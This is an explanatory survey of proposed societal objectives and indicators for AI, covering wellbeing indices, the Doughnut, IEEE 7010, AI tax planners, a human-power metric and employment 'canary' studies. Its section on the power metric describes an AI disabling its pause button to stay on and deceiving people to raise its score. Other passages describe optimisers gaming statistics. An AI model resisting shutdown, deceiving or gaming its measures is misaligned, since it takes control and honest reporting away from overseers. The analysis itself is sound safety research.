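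The paper also writes *F* as a weighted sum over people, so that designers can give more weight to those who are badly off. It doesn't require these personal weights to add up to 1, so unless designers fix the total, the AI could raise *F* by increasing the population.

The paper presents RoF as an aid to decisions, not a "ready-made universal reward function". The weights have not been calibrated, the index has not been tested in a field trial, and the company with 2,000 jobs is hypothetical. Some of the studies the paper cites support its criticism of current proxies. In one, researchers gave people chatbots that flattered them to different degrees for three weeks, and those with the more flattering chatbots became less satisfied with meeting people in person. This shows that a chatbot people like can still harm them, but it doesn't show that an AI maximising *F* would do better.

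The paper also cites the Flourishing AI Benchmark, which scored 28 models' answers on seven dimensions. It combines the scores with a geometric mean, which multiplies the seven scores and takes the seventh root. A model with six scores of 90 and one of 10 would get about 66, whereas an ordinary average would give it 79. Using a geometric mean for *F* would give the objective itself some of the protection that the minimums provide. However, the benchmark measures the quality of a model's answers and does not directly measure how people fare after using the model.

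### Enough for everyone, within limits

Some economists object to maximising any such quantity. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) draw on post-growth economics, a school that opposes pursuing GDP growth in rich countries. They argue that an AI developed in an economy devoted to endless growth would learn to pursue growth too, possibly in ways that harm humanity.

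One proposal is to replace GDP with the Doughnut, a framework by the economist Kate Raworth. Its inner ring is a set of social minimums, including health, education, employment, energy access and equality. Its outer ring is a set of ecological limits, such as those on climate change, water use and nutrient pollution. A society does well when it is between the rings, which means that everyone has enough and no limit is exceeded.

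O'Neill and colleagues call this satisficing, which here means meeting several thresholds at once without pushing any one quantity to an extreme. A gain on one threshold cannot offset a failure on another. In their hypothetical scenario, AI improves health and education but worsens employment and equality, and it eases pressure on land but increases emissions. A weighted index might record this as progress, but the Doughnut would still show the failures.

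They also find it harder to imagine disaster from an AI told to get humanity into the Doughnut than from one told to maximise GDP. This is plausible, since an AI with the Doughnut as its goal gains nothing from producing a billion times more than enough. But the world is far outside the Doughnut. By the paper's own count, humanity exceeds seven of nine planetary boundaries, and billions of people cannot meet their essential needs. If no available plan meets every threshold soon, an AI can't choose between plans using the thresholds alone. One plan might bring electricity to 500 million people ten years earlier, while another cuts emissions sooner. Choosing between them requires some measure of how bad each shortfall is, which would bring back the weights the Doughnut was supposed to avoid.

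O'Neill and colleagues would leave much of this choice to people. They want AI to be a tool for setting out policy options, which citizens would then deliberate and vote on. They would also place hard caps on resources such as the energy data centres use. They present no experiment with an AI that pursues the Doughnut, but they suggest testing scenarios in existing economic models that include social and environmental variables.

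### What IEEE 7010 asks for

IEEE 7010, the engineering standard that Schiff and colleagues helped to write, covers a similar range of measures but does not combine them into one number, so it gives an AI no objective to maximise. Its twelve domains are affect (people's positive and negative feelings), satisfaction with life, psychological wellbeing, health, work, education, economy, community, culture, government, human settlements and environment.

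Instead, it asks developers to carry out a wellbeing impact assessment that begins before a product's release and continues while people use it. They first describe what the product is for, who will use it and who else it might affect, and then consult those people. The makers of a product for schools, for example, should talk to students, teachers, parents and administrators. The developers next choose indicators for a dashboard and record where each comes from and why they chose it. They collect baseline data from the people affected and from a similar population, and repeat the measurements once the product is in use. They use the results to improve the product, then repeat the process.

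Schiff and colleagues admit that it is difficult to attribute changes to a particular product, but think developers should respond by improving the assessment. The standard doesn't specify how far an indicator may fall, or what a company must do when one falls. IEEE classes it as a "recommended practice", which gives developers recommendations rather than the requirements of a full standard. When Schiff and colleagues wrote in 2020, nobody had published a case study of its use.

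### Adding up a society

To maximise welfare, an AI would need a rule for deciding whether one person's gain justifies another's loss, which the standard leaves out. Korinek and Balwit describe one social welfare function that adds up everyone's utility, which in its simplest form is total consumption, and another, named after the philosopher John Rawls, that depends only on the utility of the worst-off person. The two can lead to very different decisions.

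Suppose a society consists of Ann, Ben and Cara, who consume everything they earn and get the same utility from the same income. Its government can choose among three tax policies. Higher taxes on Cara help Ann and Ben but discourage work and reduce total income.

| Policy | Incomes of Ann, Ben and Cara ($1,000s) | Total | Worst-off person | Equality × total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low tax | 10, 30, 110 | **150** | 10 | 50 |
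| Moderate tax | 25, 35, 60 | 120 | 25 | **85** |
| Equal incomes | 27, 27, 27 | 81 | **27** | 81 |

An AI that maximised total consumption would choose low taxes and leave Ann with $10,000. An AI that maximised the utility of the worst-off person would choose equal incomes. Compared with the moderate tax, this gives Ann another $2,000 but costs the society $39,000 in total. Many people would reject both choices.

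Adding up utilities need not favour the rich. If utility rises with the logarithm of income, a dollar is worth more to a poor person, and the sum is highest under the moderate tax. The result therefore depends on how much money is assumed to matter to people, as well as on the rule for combining their utilities. Korinek and Balwit warn that a bad welfare function does harm even when its designers mean well. They also point out that there is no general way to turn a society's conflicting preferences into one complete ranking.

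In 2000, the economist Robin Hanson proposed dividing this work in a scheme called futarchy. Elected representatives would define an official measure of national welfare, and traders in betting markets would predict how each proposed policy would affect it. The government would adopt a policy if traders expected welfare to be higher with it than without it. Hanson's slogan was "vote on values, but bet on beliefs". Like an AI maximising a welfare index, the scheme would favour whatever was expected to raise the official measure, so the outcome would depend heavily on how the representatives had defined it.

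### AI planners in simulated economies

Researchers have used AI to try to maximise the welfare of a simulated society. In the AI Economist, which the software company Salesforce introduced in 2020, simulated workers gather wood and stone and build houses for income. *From Agent Simulation to Social Simulator* (2025), a review of such work, describes an inner loop in which the workers learn how to do well under the current taxes, and an outer loop in which an AI planner changes the taxes to raise a welfare score. Both loops use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and repeats those that earn a higher reward.

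The score is equality multiplied by productivity. Productivity is total income, and equality runs from 0, when one worker earns everything, to 1, when all earn the same. The last column of the table above shows this score for Ann, Ben and Cara.

For three workers, the score equals twice the poorest income plus the middle one. With low taxes, for example, it is 2 × 10 + 30 = 50. With more workers, the weight on each income falls in equal steps from two for the poorest to zero for the richest. An extra dollar for the richest worker raises productivity but lowers equality by just enough to cancel the gain. A simple formula can thus contain a strong judgement about whose income counts, one that few people would guess from the phrase "equality times productivity".

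Salesforce's researchers reported that their planner improved the balance of equality and productivity by 16 percent over the alternatives they tested. These included a tax formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez, which sets rates according to how much people cut back their work in response to tax. When the researchers replaced the simulated workers with people recruited online, the AI's taxes did about as well as Saez's on this balance.

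Later work gives the planner better methods or a more realistic economy. *Social World Model-Augmented Mechanism Design Policy Learning* (2025) uses the same world of wood, stone and houses, in which the planner cannot see how skilled each worker is. Its method achieved a higher welfare score than two standard learning methods. One of these raised equality, but productivity fell so sharply that the overall score was lower.

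*ADAGE* (2025) uses a more conventional economic model, in which a government sets taxes to maximise households' welfare over their lifetimes. The learned taxes raised welfare well above its free-market level because households worked less. An objective based on GDP would not have counted the extra free time as a benefit, and the welfare objective did so only because the researchers had included free time in the formula.

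Recent experiments use language models for the workers, the planner or both. In *LLM Economist* (2025), 100 workers run on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta. Each chooses to work between 0 and 100 hours a week, and another language model sets the tax rates for seven income brackets. A tax year lasts 128 steps, which gives workers time to adapt, and a run of 3,000 steps covers about 23 tax years. The paper compares the planner with the Saez formula and with the 2024 US federal rates. It applies the Saez formula only once, at the start, while the AI planner can adjust its taxes as workers respond, so the comparison partly measures the ability to adjust.

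*TaxAgent* (2025) also tests a language model as a planner. The model's tax system produced a better social outcome than the three others tested, including Saez's. It achieved more equality with little loss of productivity.

These experiments show that an AI can raise a society-level score when the score is exact. In a simulation, the program that runs the economy also records every income, so the statistics are never late or wrong. The simulation represents people less reliably. Workers simulated by a hundred copies of one small language model may all react to a tax in the same mistaken way, and real taxpayers can emigrate, hide income or vote the government out.

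The planners also had very little power, since they could only change taxes within the rules of the simulation. They could not falsify income records, threaten people into working longer or remove the poorest workers from the population, although each of these could have raised one of the scores.

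## Measuring people's power or freedom instead of their welfare

A wellbeing index requires somebody to decide what makes a life go well and how much each part counts. An AI could instead aim to increase what people are able to do, and let them decide how to use those abilities. This follows the economist Amartya Sen's capability approach, which judges a society by what its members can do and be. This objective might also guard against disaster, because people who die or lose control of their lives can achieve very little.

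Jobst Heitzig of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research gave part of the reasoning for this approach in *My lab's small AI safety agenda* (2024). He argued that welfare theorists still disagree about how to define welfare after centuries of trying, and that a powerful AI that optimised a slightly wrong definition could make people's lives very bad. He concluded that powerful AI should not optimise anything, and that no person or machine should gain too much power. Heitzig and Potham (2025) later allowed some optimisation in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, which proposed an AI that would maximise human power, but only "softly".

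### Counting the goals a person can reach

The AI in their proposal has a model of the world and of how people behave when they have a given goal. It does not know or guess what anyone actually wants. A goal is any situation that a person might wish to bring about, such as living by the sea. For each possible goal *g*, the AI estimates *V*(*g*), the probability that the person would achieve it if they tried, given what they know, the mistakes they make and how others are likely to behave. The person's power, in bits, is

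*W* = log₂ *X*, where *X* = Σ *V*(*g*)^*ζ*

The sum covers all possible goals, and Heitzig and Potham set *ζ* to 2. If a person can choose among eight goals and is certain to achieve whichever they choose, *X* is 8 and *W* is 3 bits, equivalent to three yes/no choices.

Squaring the probabilities gives more weight to reliable outcomes. A choice between two certain outcomes gives *X* = 2. A choice between two coin tosses gives four possible outcomes, each with a probability of ½ if the person picks that toss, so *X* = 4 × ¼ = 1, or zero bits. A person with no choice and a certain future also has zero bits. If eight outcomes were equally likely whatever the person did, *X* would be 8 × (1/8)² = 1/8, or −3 bits. An AI could therefore raise a powerless person's score by making their future more predictable, without giving them any choice.

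Heitzig and Potham use probabilities partly because a probability cannot exceed 1. If the AI added up people's utilities instead, one person with extremely strong desires could dominate the total.

The formula includes human error so that the AI has a reason not to overwhelm people with options. Suppose a person is 20 times as likely to pick the option they want as any particular wrong one. The formula then favours a menu of 19 options, even though the person would pick the right one only about 53 percent of the time.

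The AI also assumes that people expect it to take the worst action it has not publicly ruled out. Heitzig and Potham make this assumption so that the AI gains from making binding promises, such as labelling a button with what it will do, and they don't claim that it is realistic. People can plan better when they know how the AI will respond.

### Combining people and time

At each moment, the AI combines everyone's power into one score:

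*U* = −(Σ *X*^−*ξ*)^*η*

This sum covers all the people, and the paper's experiment uses *ξ* = 1 and *η* = 1.1. The score is always negative, and a score closer to zero is better.

Suppose the population consists of Dana, who can choose between two goals, and Eli, who can choose among eight. Both are certain to achieve what they choose. The sum is 1/2 + 1/8 = 0.625, and raising it to the power 1.1 and then negating it gives a score of about −0.60.

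| Situation | Dana's *X* | Eli's *X* | Total bits | Score, *U* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2 | 8 | 4 | −0.60 |
| Dana gains two goals | 4 | 8 | 5 | **−0.34** |
| Eli gains 1,016 goals | 2 | 1,024 | **11** | −0.47 |
| Eli gains 1,016 goals and Dana loses her only choice | 1 | 1,024 | 10 | −1.00 |

An AI that just added up the bits would give Eli the extra goals, even if that meant taking away Dana's only choice. Under Heitzig and Potham's formula, two more goals for Dana are worth more than a thousand more for Eli. No gain for Eli can make up for Dana losing her only choice, because her share of the sum alone would then be 1. Heitzig and Potham chose *ξ* = 1 to get this result, which they compare to a minimal individual right.

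The protection is weaker in a larger population. If three people have two options each, the AI can improve the score by taking away one person's choice, as long as the other two each end up with more than four options. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) proves more generally that when everyone concerned starts with two options (one bit), one person's last choice is safe against any gains to *k* others if *k* is at most 2^*ξ* − 1. Protecting it against the gains of eight billion people would require a *ξ* of about 33. The score would then depend almost entirely on the least powerful people, much as Dalrymple's night-watchman AI considers only the worst-protected citizen.

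The exponent *η* discourages the AI from sacrificing everyone's power now for more power later. Suppose Dana has one bit of power in the first period and two in the second, while Eli has two and then one. The scores for the two periods total −1.457. If both had one bit and then two, the total would be −1.467, which is slightly worse. If *η* were 1, the two histories would score the same.

The AI's full objective is the expected sum of all future scores, each multiplied by *γ*^*t*, where *t* is the number of time steps until that score. The experiment sets *γ* to 0.99, so a score 69 steps ahead counts about half as much as one now. The discount keeps the sum finite while still rewarding the AI for people's later power.

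Finally, the AI chooses its actions at random, favouring those with better expected results. At the experiment's setting, if one action's expected score is half as far below zero as another's, the AI is 32 times as likely to choose it. Heitzig and Potham chose this approach because their metric will probably miss some aspects of power, and an AI that maximised it fully might push those aspects to harmful extremes. But random choice is also risky. In one of their thought experiments, the AI opens boxes of switches and has a small chance of flipping one that destroys the world.

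### Whether the score falls when people die

A death lowers the score only if the AI keeps the dead person in the sum. If Dana dies and the AI still counts her as someone with a single certain outcome, *X* = 1, the score falls from −0.60 to −1.14. If the AI drops her from the population, only Eli's term remains and the score rises to −0.10.

Births cause the opposite problem because each new person adds a term that lowers the score, however good their prospects, unless the AI counted them before they were born. Population ethics and who counts as human are central questions for an objective meant to prevent extinction, and Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that both remain unresolved.

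### Experiments and predicted behaviour

Heitzig and Potham tested the objective in a small simulated grid with one AI and one person. A locked door stood between the person and their goal, a green square. The AI did not know the person's goal and treated every open cell as a possible one. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way.

The result shows that an AI can help someone without knowing what they want. However, the grid contained only one person, so the experiment could not test how the AI would divide power between people. The grid was also small enough for the AI to store a value for every situation it might face, which is impossible for a society.

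The other results come from calculations on simple imagined situations. The AI sometimes asks people to confirm an order, in case they gave it by mistake. In the 2025 paper's calculations, the AI would ask twice if the person errs 10 percent of the time. A revised formula in the 2026 paper reduces this to once.

In another case, the AI can give someone a pill that causes a permanent coma. The pill adds an option, but taking it removes nearly all the others. With the paper's sample numbers, the AI hands it over only if the chance of the person taking it at each time step is below about one in a million. This is sensible protection against accidents, but it weakens the claim that the AI leaves the choice of ends to people, because the AI would also withhold the pill from someone who had thought carefully and wanted to take it.

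The AI can also have reasons to resist shutdown. In most of the cases Heitzig and Potham calculated, it leaves a pause button working but disables a button that would destroy it, since people would lose its help permanently. In one example from 2026, a person has 100 bits of power with the AI's help and 90 without it. If the person would press pause more than about once in eleven opportunities, the AI disables the pause button too. The AI would be hardest to stop when people depended on it most, because it would then gain the most by staying on.

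The AI can also raise the score by deceiving people. In one game, two people each have a single goal and choose whether to cooperate. When they correctly predict each other's choice, one is certain to succeed and the other has a one-in-three chance. If the AI misleads each into expecting the other not to cooperate, both cooperate and each has a 75 percent chance, which gives a higher score. Heitzig and Potham suggest adding a penalty for false beliefs.

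The 2026 paper derives the formulas from explicit axioms and reports no experiments. Heitzig and Potham plan a companion paper on estimating power in larger settings. They also describe a variant that uses the metric as a constraint, so that the AI would serve its user but could not take actions expected to reduce humanity's total power over the long run. This would let the AI pursue ordinary tasks, but they warn that a related rule, which never allows power to fall, might leave it with no permissible action.

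### Asking people how free they feel

*Freedom Is All We Need*, a forum post by Glisic, proposes measuring freedom by asking people about it. Each person would have a freedom score between 0 and 1, and a superintelligent AI would maximise the total. People might regularly answer "How free do you feel?" on a scale from 1 to 10, and divide 100 points among their values to show the AI what matters to them.

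Glisic defines freedom as the extent to which people can exercise their values, and conjectures that the feeling of freedom summarises those values, including ones people could not list. People do not feel unfree because they cannot levitate, since levitation is impossible, or because they may not rob a neighbour, if they have no wish to. Heitzig and Potham's metric, by contrast, can count robbery as one of a person's possible goals whether or not the person wants to rob anyone.

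A simple total would reward the AI for increasing the population, so Glisic would adjust it for population size. If the population grew by half, the total would have to grow by half to count as unchanged. Apart from a proposed weighting by age, this is the same as maximising the average. Glisic notices a problem with averages but doesn't mention that the adjusted total shares it. If three people score 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, the average is 0.7, and it rises to 0.9 if the third dies. An AI would then have no reason to cure that person of a treatable disease. Glisic would forbid the AI to harm anyone, but the AI could still leave the disease untreated.

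Glisic also worries that the AI could raise the scores without making anyone freer. It might persuade people that they were free, give them drugs or brain implants, or alter the votes. One proposed safeguard is to require the AI to answer every question truthfully, so people could ask whether it had drugged them. This works only if they think to ask, and Glisic concedes that the rule would be hard to write and could be gamed.

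A commenter objected that freedoms conflict, because one person's freedom to bring about a future takes away another's freedom to prevent it. Resources are limited too, and some people will want very expensive things. The commenter also asked whether someone who demands something on Monday and complains about its consequences on Tuesday should get more of the AI's help or less. Glisic replied that the AI would look for compromises, perhaps fulfilling 70 percent of each person's values at first and more as its abilities grew, and would spend less effort on people who kept changing their minds.

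This reply assumes that a compromise exists, but some disputes have none. Heitzig and Potham's metric accounts for some conflict, because each person's chance of reaching a goal depends on what others are likely to do. If two people might both want the same house, neither is certain to get it. But the 2026 paper does not examine how people use their own power to reduce other people's.

### Handing decisions to machines

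The two proposals differ most when people give up control willingly. Suppose Dana could follow any of eight careers and lets an AI choose for her. She is happy with the arrangement and rates her freedom at 0.9.

Heitzig and Potham's metric still gives her 3 bits as long as the AI would change her career if she asked. If the AI's choice becomes final, she drops to zero bits, even if the AI chose the career she would have picked. Her reported score stays at 0.9 in both cases, and would fall only if she later wanted a different career and could not have it. A freedom survey could therefore miss a permanent loss of control that people did not mind or had not noticed.

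The modelled measure can register that loss only if the AI's model is right about what Dana could still do. After years of letting the AI decide, she may no longer know how to find work herself, and a model that left this out would still give her 3 bits. Heitzig and Potham warn that a "convenient" but inaccurate model could lead to wishful thinking. They also suggest making the AI assume it might break down at any time, so it has a reason to keep people able to manage without it.

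The AI's estimate would be hard to check against outside evidence. Moon and Boudreaux (2026) write in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* that no widely accepted metrics exist for tracking how far AI erodes human decision-making. They cite theories that, beyond some threshold, people may no longer have the skills, institutions or political standing to take back control of decisions.

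## Leaving the indicators to human observers

The wellbeing index, the power metric and the impact penalty each give an AI a reason to raise a number or keep it steady. Another approach is to keep societal indicators out of the AI's objective and leave them for the people who oversee it to monitor. This is the role called a reading in the drug example.

The main argument for this position comes from Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure tends to become less reliable once somebody pursues it. Suppose an AI can choose among 1,000 plans, and ten of them would make life expectancy look much better than it is, perhaps because hospitals would stop recording some deaths. An AI that chooses for unrelated reasons will pick one of those ten about 1 percent of the time. An AI that picks the plan with the highest reported life expectancy will almost always pick one of them, because it is selecting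 for the flaws in the statistic.

Developers can undo this separation without meaning to. If a company keeps the versions of its AI under which an indicator rose and retrains the others, it is selecting for that indicator, even though the AI's objective doesn't include it.

### What an alarm needs

Observers have to choose the indicators, set thresholds in advance, and give someone the authority to act when an indicator crosses one. The data also have to arrive early enough for action to help.

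Alarm thresholds are hard to set because disasters are rare. Suppose a disaster is under way in 1 percent of years, and an alarm sounds in 95 percent of those years but also in 5 percent of normal ones. In 10,000 years there would be 100 disaster years, with 95 alarms, and 9,900 normal years, with 495 alarms. Only 95 of the 590 alarms, or 16 percent, would sound in disaster years.

| Alarm | Sounds in disaster years | Sounds in normal years | Chance that an alarm means disaster |
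|---|---|---|---|
| One indicator | 95% | 5% | 16% |
| One indicator with a stricter threshold | 70% | 0.5% | 59% |
| Two independent indicators, both over the threshold | 90% | 0.25% | 78% |

A stricter threshold makes each alarm more believable but misses more disasters. Requiring two indicators to agree works better if they are independent, but an ordinary recession would set off the alarms for both unemployment and output.

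An alarm that is right 16 percent of the time is still useful. When it sounds, the estimated chance of disaster rises from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 6, which is enough to justify an urgent investigation but not switching off every AI system in a country. Officials who did that after each alarm would be wrong about five times for every time they were right, and people would soon stop listening to them. This favours responding in stages, starting with the least disruptive steps and taking drastic ones only after further evidence.

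### The "Canaries" studies

Three economists at Stanford University have been tracking the employment of young workers, one possible early sign of harm from AI. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for American employers. The main sample covers between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month, at firms that appear in the data throughout the period from January 2021 to June 2026.

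They sort occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could help with or take over. They then compare workers aged 22 to 25 in the two most exposed groups with those in the other three. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of these young workers fell by about 11 percent in the exposed occupations and grew by about 10 percent in the rest. For every 100 jobs at the start, the exposed occupations had 89 at the end and the others had 110, a gap of 19 percent. With data to July 2025, the gap was 15 percent.

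Broader indicators would not have shown this. Employment in the whole sample rose by about 6 percent, and even in the most exposed fifth of occupations it rose by 4 percent, because workers aged 22 to 25 are less than a tenth of the total and older workers showed no comparable gap. Layoff figures would not have shown it either, because firms hired fewer young people into exposed jobs while young workers left those jobs at a lower rate than before.

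Some evidence suggests that AI caused the decline in young people's employment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used data on how people use Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to separate occupations where users mostly hand tasks over to it from those where they mostly work alongside it. Young people's employment fell in the first group, with no similar fall in the second group. The decline was also steepest in the states where people used Claude most.

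But the economists call their results descriptive and warn against reading them as effects of AI. They find a gap of 18 percentage points for young workers between the most exposed fifth of occupations and the least exposed fifth. The gap shrinks to 9 points when they adjust for how many workers in each occupation have degrees. This could mean that something else hurt educated young workers, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. It could also mean that AI is best at what people learn in college, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's effect.

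There is also a trade-off between fast data and representative data. The payroll figures for June were published by August, but they come from one company's clients, which are larger than the average firm. The American Community Survey, a national survey by the Census Bureau, covers the country better, but the economists could use it only up to 2024. For 2022 to 2024, it shows a gap of about 2 points, which could be due to chance, while the payroll data show a gap of 13 points.

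### Remote work and other explanations

Working from home may explain much of the decline. In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) argue that it makes junior staff harder to supervise and slows their learning, so firms prefer experienced workers. Working from home also spread through largely the same occupations as AI. When Lambert and Schindler ranked occupations by exposure to each, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean an identical order. Software developers are near the top of both lists and electricians near the bottom.

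Lambert and Schindler studied 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. Taken separately, high exposure to AI and high exposure to remote work each predicted a fall of around 5 percentage points in junior workers' share of new hires by 2025. When they included both in the same calculation, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero. Firms that had advertised remote or hybrid jobs in 2021 and 2022 also later hired relatively fewer juniors.

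The timing also fits remote work better than AI. David Deming points out in Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* that the relative decline in junior hiring began in early 2022, months before ChatGPT existed. Liberty Street Economics, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's blog, also dates the rise in youth unemployment to before AI's rapid spread.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this explanation using Lambert and Schindler's measure of remote work, and the 18-point gap they had found fell only to 15 points. They also followed Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could with payroll data, and AI exposure still predicted fewer junior hires. The disagreement therefore seems to come largely from the data, since Lambert and Schindler used online career profiles and job advertisements. On timing, Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that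 exposed occupations boomed during the pandemic and had returned to their earlier relative position by late 2022. A return to normal would have stopped there, but the decline continued for more than three years.

A third study, Fairlie and Wu's *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (2026), found no sign of the damage in unemployment. It used the monthly government survey behind the official American unemployment rate and compared June to August 2026 with earlier summers, because recent graduates' unemployment is nearly two percentage points higher in those months than in the rest of the year. Their unemployment did not spike in 2026, and it did not rise significantly relative to that of older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting graduates who wanted a job but weren't looking for one added almost two points to the rate, but this broader rate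 did not increase significantly either.

These results don't contradict the payroll study, because a graduate who fails to become a programmer and takes a job in a shop still counts as employed. The survey also covers far fewer people than the payroll data, so it could miss a modest effect. But anyone who had relied on graduate unemployment would have missed the warning that was growing stronger in the payroll data.

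### Attributing a change

The impact penalty used a world without the AI as its baseline. Human observers can't see that world, so they use comparison groups. If a company introduced an AI in stages, as proposed for the flourishing index, the people who didn't have it yet would be such a group. But ChatGPT became available to every occupation at once, so observers have to compare against the occupations that AI affects least, although these differ from the others in many other ways, including how easily people can do them from home.

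A comparison group also hides any change that affects both groups. If AI reduced employment by 5 percent in every occupation, the gap between exposed and unexposed workers would not change. Observers therefore also need the overall figures, where it is hardest to separate the effects of AI from those of interest rates, trade and other factors. According to *The Capability Transfer* (2026), the European Central Bank concluded that the evidence could not yet tie the pattern in its own region to either generative AI or remote work.

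A government could accept that the warning was real and still choose the wrong response if it misjudged the cause. Lambert and Schindler are fairly optimistic, since better management could solve the problems that remote work creates for beginners. If AI were the main cause, they think more dramatic policies would be needed.

### Measuring human influence

Employment is only one way people influence society. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control little by little as AI replaces them, and it proposes indicators for the economy, culture and politics. The last column of the table gives a harmless reason why each indicator might change.

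| Area | Proposed measures | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | AI's share of GDP, separate from labour and capital; the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI mainly makes; spending by AI without supervision | AI does more work that people still direct |
| Culture | The share of popular content that people mainly create; how common and how deep relationships with AI are | Writers use AI to publish more of their own ideas |
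| Politics | The complexity of laws; AI's role in courts, policymaking and security; how well democratic mechanisms still influence outcomes | Laws become more complex because they regulate more things |

They also want early warnings of feedback loops between these areas. For example, companies that profit from replacing workers could spend the money on influencing the rules about doing so. The warnings would include measures of how far AI takes part in lobbying.

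Kulveit and colleagues note that labour's share of American GDP has stayed around 60 percent for over a century, so a large fall would stand out. Most of the other measures have no such history, which makes it hard to say what a normal value is. Kulveit and colleagues list the thresholds beyond which people could no longer recover their influence as an open research question. Without an answer, observers can record a trend but have little basis for choosing the level at which to act.

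Another problem, raised in *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, is that many proposed metrics mostly track how much people use AI. Programmers who let AI write all their code may have lost control of their work, or they may be getting far more done of what they wanted. The post suggests adding interviews and other social research to find out which. Moon and Boudreaux would measure control over decisions more directly, by tracking the number of humans in "decisive coalitions", the groups whose agreement is enough to settle a matter. On a committee of five that decides by majority, any three members can settle a vote. If an AI replaces one human, the remaining four can still outvote it, but if AIs replace three, they can decide everything by voting together.

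Some monitoring already exists. The website *Tracking AI Influence* collects indicators of AI's role in the economy, culture and society, and Stanford researchers update their employment figures monthly on the Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard*. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines real conversations with AI assistants for signs that people are losing control of their own beliefs and choices. In some conversations, the AI wrote complete scripts for personal decisions that involved the user's values, and users appeared to follow them word for word. Potentially disempowering conversations became more common over time in user feedback data, but the researchers could not establish why, so the attribution problem also applies outside economic statistics.

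### From watching to acting

Critics can object that watching indicators changes nothing unless people have agreed on what to do in response. The employment gap supports this objection. Brynjolfsson and colleagues published their first warning in August 2025, the gap widened over the following year, and economists are still debating the cause. The Brynjolfsson paper does not specify how large a gap should prompt action.

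Kulveit and colleagues doubt that noticing the problem would be enough. Limiting AI's influence usually means giving up some of its benefits, so companies have a reason to get around the limits, and countries that adopt them may fall behind those that don't. The researchers expect such limits to serve mostly as stopgaps, and to need international coordination even to do that.

The best answer is to agree on the response before an indicator signals harm, and where possible to tie it to the harm instead of the cause. American unemployment insurance already works this way. When a state's unemployment passes levels set in law, the state extends benefits, and nobody has to prove whether a recession, a trade dispute or automation caused the job losses. Under a similar rule, firms could receive money to train beginners once young people's employment fell far enough, which would help whether AI or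 remote work was responsible. But pausing an AI system does no good if the system isn't the cause, so the agreed response in that case could begin with an investigation and give a named authority access to the company's records.

Firm rules bring back some of the pressure that untargeted indicators were meant to avoid. If a 25 percent employment gap triggered a tax on AI companies, those companies would have a reason to dispute the figures, lobby for a different list of exposed occupations or persuade their customers to change job titles. Payroll records from many employers are harder to influence than a single company's report, and several independent sources are harder still, but an indicator with serious consequences will face more pressure than one that nobody acts on.

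People must also remain able to carry out the response they agreed on. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations check whether they could return decisions to people, which requires keeping the necessary expertise and institutions. A hospital, for example, could run its scheduling without AI for a week each year. If the staff no longer knew how, this would show that the hospital could not safely switch the system off, whatever its indicators showed.

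## Would a catastrophe move the indicators in time?

History offers a partial test of the canary rationale, because people recorded deaths, jobs, wages or output before and after many past disasters.

### Covid-19 and the comparison with AI

Covid-19 is the clearest recent case of a disaster that moved the indicators, raising deaths and lowering output. The World Health Organization estimated 14.9 million excess deaths worldwide in 2020 and 2021, while governments had reported only 5.4 million deaths from the disease. Excess mortality includes deaths from every cause, so it would also be useful in a disaster whose cause nobody had yet identified.

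Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, puts the mortality rate of Covid-19 at about 0.3 percent, which is far too low to explain the fall of nearly 4 percent in American output. Economists often describe output with the formula

*Y* = *K*^(1/3) *L*^(2/3)

where *Y* is output, *K* is capital such as machines and buildings, and *L* is labour. Losing 0.3 percent of workers lowers *Y* by only 0.2 percent, a twentieth of the actual fall. GDP fell mostly because people already knew about the danger and tried to avoid it, so the episode says little about dangers that nobody has noticed.

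Jones uses the pandemic to ask how much the United States should spend on reducing the risk that AI kills everyone. American agencies value preventing one death at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head. If the danger falls within the next 10 to 20 years, that could justify spending 5 to 10 percent of income each year. The justified amount is lower because the spending may not work, but Jones's model still usually supports more than 1 percent of GDP a year.

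The comparison is good evidence that societies will give up a lot of output to avoid a risk of this size, but not that an AI disaster would lower output. Even the spending Jones recommends would affect GDP differently, because safety researchers' salaries count towards it, whereas a closed restaurant produces nothing. Jones says the analogy has many limitations and sees little reason to think that 4 percent was the right amount to give up.

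### Disasters that raise the numbers

GDP leaves out what an economy already owns. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles American GDP, says in *How are GDP and related income measures of the national accounts affected by a disaster?* that when a disaster destroys buildings and equipment produced in earlier years, the loss does not directly change a state's GDP. GDP falls if the disaster interrupts production, but rebuilding counts as new production.

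GDP captures even less of the damage to natural resources. In Marketplace's *One economic boost we could live without* (2010), the economist Robert Repetto observed that GDP does not go down when an oil spill destroys fisheries or spawning grounds, although people may lose income for years. GDP leaves out the fish that nobody catches and sells, but it never subtracts the damage to the fish stock.

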